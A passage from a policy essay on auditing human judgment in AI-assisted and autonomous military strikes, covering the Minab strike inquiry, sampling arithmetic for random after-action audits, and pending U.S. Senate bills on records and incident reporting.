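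The two accounts may be compatible. People could have put the compound on the list years ago, and their successors could have relied on software for checks that analysts used to make by hand. In that case people would have made the original error, and the use of AI would have helped it go uncorrected. This is only a guess at how the reports fit together. No published official finding establishes or rules out that an automated tool played a part.

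The Pentagon's policy review would not have covered Maven, since Directive 3000.09 does not apply to software that only advises people. Witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab attack could provide evidence for or against that view only if investigators determined how long people spent on the target and what they looked at.

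The handling of the inquiry has limited what others can learn from it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted the findings to the command in April. Sources told Cohen that CENTCOM then restricted access to the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. Analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a review of all the relevant intelligence. A US official defended this by saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from failures that went back years. Both points are plausible, but neither required CENTCOM to withhold early lessons from its own planners.

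### When the US military has to investigate

Some duties to investigate come from treaties. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the most serious violations of the conventions and bring them to trial, and Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches. The United States carries out its obligations through Pentagon Directive 2311.01, last reissued in 2020. The directive requires personnel to report an incident up the chain of command if a commander or other responsible official determines, from credible information, that it may involve a war crime or another violation of the law of war. The military must then investigate where appropriate.

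Civilian deaths don't always involve a violation, so the Pentagon created a separate process for them. It told commands in a December 2023 instruction to assess reports of civilian harm, including those from outside the military, and to decide whether American operations had more likely than not caused the harm. Such an assessment can establish that people died without examining who made which decision. A commander may order a fuller investigation to examine those decisions.

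Neither duty applies when no crime is suspected and no civilian is harmed. For example, a brigade commander might copy the previous day's limits and hit only tanks, or an operator might stop watching while the munition destroys a lawful target.

The staff who carry out these assessments have also lost much of their institutional support. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to put specialists in civilian harm into its commands, and Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law to support them. In early 2025, under Hegseth, the department moved to close the center and the policy office that led the work. Only Congress can abolish the center, but the department can leave it with few staff and little work. A resolution to impeach Hegseth, which Representative Thomas Massie filed in September 2026, notes that the Minab strike came after Hegseth moved to repeal the military's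 civilian-protection requirements, according to Crust News. This timing doesn't prove that the cuts caused the strike. Bloomberg's sources listed staffing cuts among the causes, but the review they described was still secret.

With fewer specialists, there are also fewer people to notice that an attack needs examining. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Cooper at a hearing how many schools American forces had bombed. He replied that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions", according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. He said he had no way to corroborate claims about other schools or medical facilities, and that CENTCOM had not investigated any other allegations of civilian harm.

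One investigation for 13,629 munitions is a rate of about 0.007%. This rate measures how often CENTCOM investigated, and gives almost no information about how often its forces harmed civilians or how often its commanders skipped a check.

### What inquiries miss when they follow visible harm

Suppose a military carries out 10,000 attacks, and the commander checks for civilians just before launch in 9,000 of them. Checking lowers the chance that an attack kills civilians from 5% to 1%. Investigators examine every attack that kills a civilian and no others.

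| | Commander checked | Commander did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks that kill civilians, all investigated | 90 | 50 |
| Attacks that nobody investigates | 8,910 | 950 |

The investigators would do a good job on 140 attacks and still get a misleading picture. They would find that commanders had skipped the check in 36% of those attacks, when the true figure across all attacks is 10%, and they would miss 950 of the 1,000 attacks in which commanders skipped it. Checking cuts the risk by four-fifths, but nobody could calculate that without knowing about the attacks that went well. Someone reading the files might conclude that checking doesn't help much, because 90 of the 140 deadly attacks followed a proper check.

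These numbers overstate how many deadly attacks investigators would find, because investigators rarely hear about every death. If only one deadly attack in five were reported, they would learn of 10 of the 1,000 unchecked attacks.

Whether harm comes to light depends partly on where it happens. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at first called it a "righteous strike". Journalists could reach the capital, and they traced the driver of the car that was hit, an aid worker, and interviewed his family. The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September. If a munition without a radio link hit a farm trailer in an occupied valley, there might be no video, no reporter and no complaint in a language that staff at headquarters could read.

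The Patriot cases show the danger of waiting until someone dies to fix a fault. The identification system had failed in exercises, but those failures led only to bad scores, and the system was not fixed before the war.

Knowing that an attack ended badly can also distort how investigators judge the people involved. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions, many of them medical, and told participants how each had turned out. Participants rated the same decision, made with the same information, as worse when the outcome was bad. An investigator who knows that the building was a school will find it hard to judge how suspicious the old database entry should have looked the day before. Investigators never make that judgment about a commander who took the same risk with a different entry and happened to hit a barracks.

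## How an audit of human judgment after attacks would work

Investigators who start from visible harm see a skewed sample of attacks. A military could correct for this with after-action audits, which are planned examinations of attacks chosen at random, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. Auditors would use the records of these attacks to see whether people exercised judgment. Airlines have done something similar for decades. They analyze data from ordinary flights, and some put trained observers in the cockpit to note how crews handle small mistakes, so they can learn without waiting for a crash.

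An examination after an attack may not show whether people exercised judgment, because that depends on what the records contain. This is true even if the fourth premise is right that only such an examination can show it.

### The records auditors would need

| Record | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Which target profile, boundary and time limit the munition had, and what it would do if the link dropped |
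| Orders and control measures | What the commander allowed, who was to supervise, and which reports the commander had when deciding |
| The operator's display, with times | Which picture the operator could see, how clear it was and for how long |
| Sensor data | What else was near the target, such as a civilian car |
| The weapon's reason for selecting the target | Which profile the target matched, and how strongly |
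| Human inputs | Who confirmed, changed or aborted something, and when |
| Outcome | What the munition hit and whom it harmed |

These records start out in different places. The brigade's staff have the order, the control station logs the operator's inputs, and the munition carries the sensor data. The clocks used to timestamp them have to agree. If a munition takes ten seconds from selecting a target to hitting it, a three-second difference between two clocks could make an operator who saw the target for five seconds appear to have seen it for two.

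Engineers tend to save what the sensors detected rather than what a person could see, so the display log is easy to overlook. But an image that reached the control station is not evidence of judgment if the operator had another munition's feed open at the time. Logs can also correct what honest witnesses remember, as the Vincennes data showed.

A munition that uses a neural network computes a score from a picture and attacks if the score is high enough. Engineers can save the picture and the score, then later run the same software on the picture with parts of it covered to find out whether the score depended on, for example, the vehicle's tracks or its shadow. This works only if the Army has kept that version of the software. An explanation that software writes after the attack may be plausible but wrong.

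Auditors also need records of attacks that commanders considered and called off. A commander who cancels one launch in four after reading the morning's reports is probably thinking about those reports, but auditors couldn't tell that from records of only the launches that went ahead.

### Auditing one attack

Suppose the random draw picks an attack that the brigade carried out three weeks ago with its loitering munition. Officials had approved the munition for open ground, with one operator per munition. Before the auditors see the file, a clerk removes everything about the outcome.

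The auditors first compare the order with the approved conditions. The commander signed the order at 6:50. It allowed strikes on tracked armored vehicles inside the six-by-four-kilometer area until 8:30, excluding the two villages, with an operator watching. The ground is open, as the approval assumed. But the duty list shows one operator for three munitions, and the auditors find no sign that anyone noticed this departed from the approved conditions.

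Next, they compare the munition's settings with the order. The crew launched at 7:05 and set the timer to 85 minutes, so the search would end at 8:30 as ordered. The target profile and the boundary also match the order.

The auditors then turn to the commander. At 5:00, reconnaissance had shown an empty road. A second flight at 6:15 showed nine cars heading back to one of the villages. The staff opened that report at 6:38 and redrew the boundary over the next twelve minutes to exclude the road. The commander had current information, enough time to use it and a way to change the attack. The new boundary is good evidence that somebody thought about the cars, and an interview confirms that the commander asked for the change.

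The operator's part in the attack looks worse. The munition selected a target at 7:41:10 and hit it at 7:41:20. The operator's screen showed a different munition's feed until 7:41:16, which left four seconds to stop the strike. In tests, the fastest operators needed five seconds to recognize a mistake and get an abort command through. The operator remembers watching the whole approach but could not have stopped the strike. A separate interviewer, who keeps the outcome from the auditors, learns that two other operators were sick and that nobody had told the commander.

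The auditors write down their findings before they open the rest of the file. The commander exercised judgment before the launch, but the supervision that the order required did not take place, so they record control as inadequate. They then learn that the munition destroyed a tank in an empty field, so no incident investigation would have examined the attack.

A second pair of auditors should judge the same file without seeing the first pair's answer. If the two pairs often disagree, the standard is too vague. They would probably disagree often if asked whether judgment was "appropriate". The auditors in this example asked narrower questions about what each person knew, how long they had, what they could still change, and whether anything they did suggests they considered it. If jamming had cut the link, the auditors would have dropped the questions about the operator and asked whether the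 commander had knowingly accepted an unsupervised search.

### How many attacks to examine

Suppose control is inadequate in 5% of a large number of attacks. The chance that a random sample of 59 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951, or about 95%

Rarer problems need larger samples.

| Share of attacks with inadequate control | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
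| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The arithmetic is the same as for a clean test record, but an audit has the advantage that attacks don't have to be independent of each other, as test trials do, because the randomness comes from how the sample is drawn. The sample has to be drawn from a complete list of attacks, including those in which the munition found nothing.

The auditors also have to recognize a bad case when they see one. If they recognize only 60%, the 5% of bad attacks shrinks to a detectable 3%, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 59 falls to

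1 − 0.97⁵⁹ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

Auditors would need to review 99 attacks to get back to 95%. If they also wrongly fault 2% of the good attacks, they will report about one false case in every 59 attacks reviewed, so a single finding doesn't prove there is a problem.

Missing records can weaken an audit more. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks had inadequate control, and 40 of those 50 are among 200 attacks with no usable records. Only 10 of the other 800 attacks had inadequate control, so auditors who sample 59 of those 800 have only a little over a 50% chance of finding one.

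Finding one bad attack also gives little idea of how common such attacks are. If auditors fault 3 of 59 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 14%. If they fault 20 of 400, it narrows to about 3% to 8%.

Auditors may want to look harder where they expect trouble, for example at attacks in which the link failed. They then have to weight the results. Suppose the link failed in 200 of 1,000 attacks, and auditors examine 40 of those and 40 of the rest. They find 8 bad cases in the first group and 1 in the second. The raw share is 9 out of 80, or 11%, but the estimate for all 1,000 attacks is

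(200 × 8/40 + 800 × 1/40) / 1,000 = 6%

Weapons that skipped the senior review also deserve extra attention, because auditors may have no approved conditions to compare the orders with. Auditors could find these weapons through the defense act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Congress also receives annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

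In the earlier example of 10,000 attacks, commanders skipped the last check for civilians in 10%. A random sample of 300 attacks would include about 30 without that check, and only one or two of those 30 would have killed anyone. Auditors would get a roughly correct estimate of how often commanders skip the check, mostly from attacks that no one would otherwise have investigated.

The work is feasible. If two people spend two days on each file, 59 files take 236 working days, or about a year of one person's time. But an audit gives direct evidence only about the attacks in the sample. For any other attack, it gives a rate. That rate is better evidence than a test record because it comes from real operations, but it doesn't show what the commander did in that attack. The military therefore has to keep records of every attack, even if auditors open few of them.

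### Senator Kelly's bill

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026, would require some of these records. Autonomous weapons would have to record, as far as practicable, target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a "post-engagement review" of whether the weapon and its use complied with the bill.

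The list omits two things that mattered in the example, the commander's order and the reconnaissance reports, and "human operator actions" might not cover a third, what was on the operator's screen. The bill also doesn't require anyone to carry out a review. The main duty reviewers would check is the Pentagon's duty to design and use weapons in a way that "enables" people to exercise responsibility over force. The bill defines this responsibility as an ability, so on a literal reading an attack could comply even if nobody supervised it, as long as people were able to.

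Kelly's other main proposal is a central store of reports on incidents, failures and near misses. Units would have to report any case in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". For example, if a munition selected a tractor and the operator cancelled the strike, the unit would have to file a report even though nobody was hurt and no investigation started.

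Reports of cancelled strikes are direct evidence that a person exercised control. They could also help reviewers estimate what share of mistakes operators catch in real operations. If operators cancel 40 mistaken strikes on tractors and miss 10, they catch 80% of the mistakes. But if units report only half of the cancellations, the records will show 20 catches and 10 misses, and the rate will appear to be 67%.

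The unsupervised strike on a real tank would be harder to identify. Units would also have to report "human-machine interaction failures affecting command or operator control", and an operator's switching among three screens might count as one. But someone would have to realize this had happened, and they would have little reason to check after a successful strike.

Kelly wants the Pentagon to model the reporting on aviation safety systems. Pilots and controllers have sent confidential reports to NASA since 1976 under the best-known American system. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People report their own mistakes partly because NASA has no power to punish them. Under Kelly's bill, the Secretary of Defense would both run the repository and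 be in charge of everyone who submits reports to it. Operators could raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", but only about a weapon's reliability or its interface. An operator who thought the commander had assigned too many munitions would not clearly have the same protection.

A parallel bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would fill one of the gaps by adding the accountable commander's identity to the records. It also calls for secure logging, which would make it harder for a unit to alter its records. But it defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, so the file might name a general hundreds of kilometers away and omit the brigade commander who drew the boundary. The bill would also bar uncrewed weapons that lose their link from attacking anything an authorized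 operator hadn't already selected. That would rule out the jammed munition's search, one of the hardest attacks to audit.

### What the Senate committee kept

The U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee included much of Kelly's text in its draft of the annual defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026, section 1647).

| Provision | Kelly's bill (S. 4682) | Committee's section 1647 (S. 4784) |
|---|---|---|
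| Records for "post-engagement review" | Required as far as practicable | Kept almost word for word |
| Repository of incidents and near misses | Required | Kept |
| Reports of targets selected against a commander's intent, even without a strike | Required | Kept |
| Aviation safety reporting as the model | Required as far as practicable | Kept |
| Protected channel for operators' concerns | Required | Kept |
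| Classified briefings to Congress on incident trends | At least every six months | Left out; an annual report on how the Pentagon carries out the section, until 2037 |
| Certification by the Pentagon's testing director before fielding | Required for weapons that can work unsupervised | Replaced by a review under the research chief or another official |

The committee also kept the Coons-Reed bill's three-year limit on approvals.

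Section 1647 reaches further than Directive 3000.09 in one respect. It applies to AI that helps validate a target or decide whether to attack it in lethal operations, even when a person fires the weapon. It would probably cover some uses of software like Maven, so investigators of a strike like the one in Minab might have records of the software's proposals and its operators' actions.

But the section exempts many supervised defenses against missiles and massed attacks from the duty to keep records. Patriot batteries like those that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could be exempt. The duty to report incidents might still apply, because it is in a different subsection.

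The committee's version also seems to contain a drafting error. In Kelly's bill, reviewers would use the records to check compliance with subsection (a), which contains the duty to enable human responsibility. The committee copied that reference, but subsection (a) in its version is a policy of maximizing the use of autonomy and AI while providing "appropriate human oversight". Reviewers could still ask about oversight and the law of war, because the policy mentions both, but they would have a clearer standard if the reference were to subsection (c), which now contains the duty on human responsibility.

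Like Kelly's bill, section 1647 requires records that would make a review possible, but it doesn't require anyone to do the review. It doesn't call for a random sample or name an auditor. Basumallik and colleagues add that the section doesn't directly address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether officials could still waive the existing requirements.

None of this is law yet. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On 14 July, a motion to advance the bill toward debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July and attached a disputed bill on voter identification. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026)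 lists further motions to take up the Senate bill, the last on 27 July, but no vote to pass it. Section 1647 could still be changed or removed before a defense bill becomes law.

### Whether records can show judgment

The most basic objection to auditing is that logs record actions, while judgment happens partly in someone's head. Suppose two operators watch the same tank for ten seconds without touching anything, one checking that it isn't a tractor and the other thinking about something else. Their logs would be identical, and in an interview both would say they were paying attention.

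Auditors can reply that they often don't need to know what a person was thinking. They can show that judgment was impossible, as it was for the operator who had four seconds. They can also look for evidence of thought, such as zooming in on a vehicle or asking a question over the radio. Commanders leave more of this evidence than operators because they work through reports, staff and drafts.

The Army could also test the same crews' attention between missions. Airports test screeners by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether they notice them. A similar test during an attack could distract an operator at the wrong moment. Testing between missions would measure how often a crew notices, but not whether an operator was paying attention in a particular attack. The objection therefore still applies to an operator who rightly did nothing, because auditors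 can show that this person had the chance to decide, but often not that they decided.

An audit is still possible when a loitering munition destroys its own memory by exploding and a jammed link stops it from sending data first. The control station can keep a copy of the settings, and the order and the reconnaissance reports stay with the brigade. If the link works, the munition can also send a picture and a score when it selects a target. If the link is down, nobody could have supervised the strike anyway, so the audit examines the judgment the commander made before launch.

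When the weapon explodes, auditors lose evidence of how it behaved. A drone can photograph the wreck later, but the photographs may not show that a car was passing at the time of the attack. Engineers could store the data in a part that survives the explosion, but this would add weight, and they would have to encrypt the data in case the enemy recovered it.

Auditors should count missing files instead of replacing them with complete ones. Suppose that out of 59 attacks they find human judgment adequate in 44 and inadequate in 3, and can't assess the other 12. The share of attacks in the sample with inadequate judgment is then between 3/59 and 15/59, or about 5% to 25%. If most of the 12 come from a single battalion, the auditors should visit it.

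Hindsight bias is easier to deal with, because auditors can judge an attack without being told its outcome. This won't work for a widely reported strike, but most attacks in a random sample will be much less well known.

### People who know that auditors may be watching

Once audits begin, people will start producing records to satisfy the auditors. A commander might add a paragraph to every order stating that the staff considered civilian traffic. An operator might click on each feed once a minute to leave evidence that they were paying attention.

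Some of the changes people make because they expect an audit are harmless, and some are what the audit is meant to produce. An operator who keeps the right feed on screen because an auditor might check is still supervising the munition. A standard paragraph copied into orders is worse, because it makes careless orders look careful. Auditors can compare orders, and identical wording in forty of them is a warning sign. They should also rely more on automatic equipment logs than on forms that people fill in.

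A more serious risk is that operators will cancel good strikes to look careful. If an operator aborts an attack on a real tank, the tank may go on to kill soldiers. Auditors therefore have to examine cancelled strikes too, and fault thoughtless cancellations just as they would thoughtless strikes.

How much people perform for the record will depend on what happens to them afterwards. Units will hide their problems if every poor finding ends a career, but an audit without consequences could become a way of processing misconduct quietly. The aviation rule is a reasonable compromise. Auditors would use honest mistakes as lessons and would pass suspected crimes to investigators, as Pentagon rules on the law of war already require. The objection can't be fully answered, because the line between a mistake and recklessness would still be hard to draw.

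### Secrecy and delay

Auditors need to see rules of engagement, target profiles and intelligence reports, all of which are secret. A government will therefore choose people with security clearances, who often come from the military they are auditing and may hope to work there again.

Oversight of other secret work has partly solved this problem. In Britain, a commissioner who has held high judicial office oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers. The commissioner's inspectors examine classified files and publish an annual report that covers serious errors in the use of those powers. A similar office could audit attacks, draw its own samples and publish totals, such as the share of attacks in which control was inadequate. The office would at least have to be outside the chain of command that ordered the attacks. Legislators with security clearances could see more than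 the published totals.

A secret audit could still be useful to the military, but outsiders would have to trust its totals because they couldn't check whether the list of attacks was complete or the standard was strict. A family in one of the villages would probably never learn what the auditors concluded about the strike that hit their house.

The family could also object, correctly, that an audit comes too late for them. Examining a strike three weeks later can't stop it, and a random audit will never cover most of the people a munition harms. It can't replace live supervision, an investigation when civilians die, or compensation. The case for an audit rests on its effect on later attacks, so it depends on how quickly somebody acts on the findings.

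### Getting the findings to reviewers and commanders

Commanders can be the first to act on an audit's findings. If auditors find that operators watching three munitions had too little time to intervene in 11 of 20 attacks, a brigade can assign more operators within days or launch fewer munitions at once, without a new approval.

The officials who approved the munition need the same finding, along with facts about how brigades use it, such as the terrain and the ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks. If officials assumed one operator per munition and brigades usually assign one operator to three munitions, they can have crews tested at that workload, then tighten the condition or withdraw the approval. Engineers might add an alarm that sounds whenever a munition selects a target. Audits would also show testers what crews in the field had missed, so they would know which mistakes to plant in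 the next trial.

Officials could decide in advance which result would reopen an approval. If they can tolerate inadequate control in 5% of attacks but not in 15%, they could agree to reopen the approval whenever auditors fault at least 6 attacks in a random sample of 59. If the true rate were 5%, they would reopen it by chance about 7% of the time. If the true rate were 15%, they would reopen it about 89% of the time. Fixing the rule beforehand also makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result during a war.

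The findings should go to commanders and reviewers at the same time. Both should have to respond, because a military can leave a known fault unfixed, as happened with Patriot. Section 1647 would require the Pentagon to share lessons from the incident repository across the department, but the repository provisions don't require anyone to respond to them. A better rule would give the commander and the approving officials thirty days to make a change or explain in writing why they won't. Auditors could draw a new sample a few months later. If operators still had too little time in half of the attacks, the change would not have worked.
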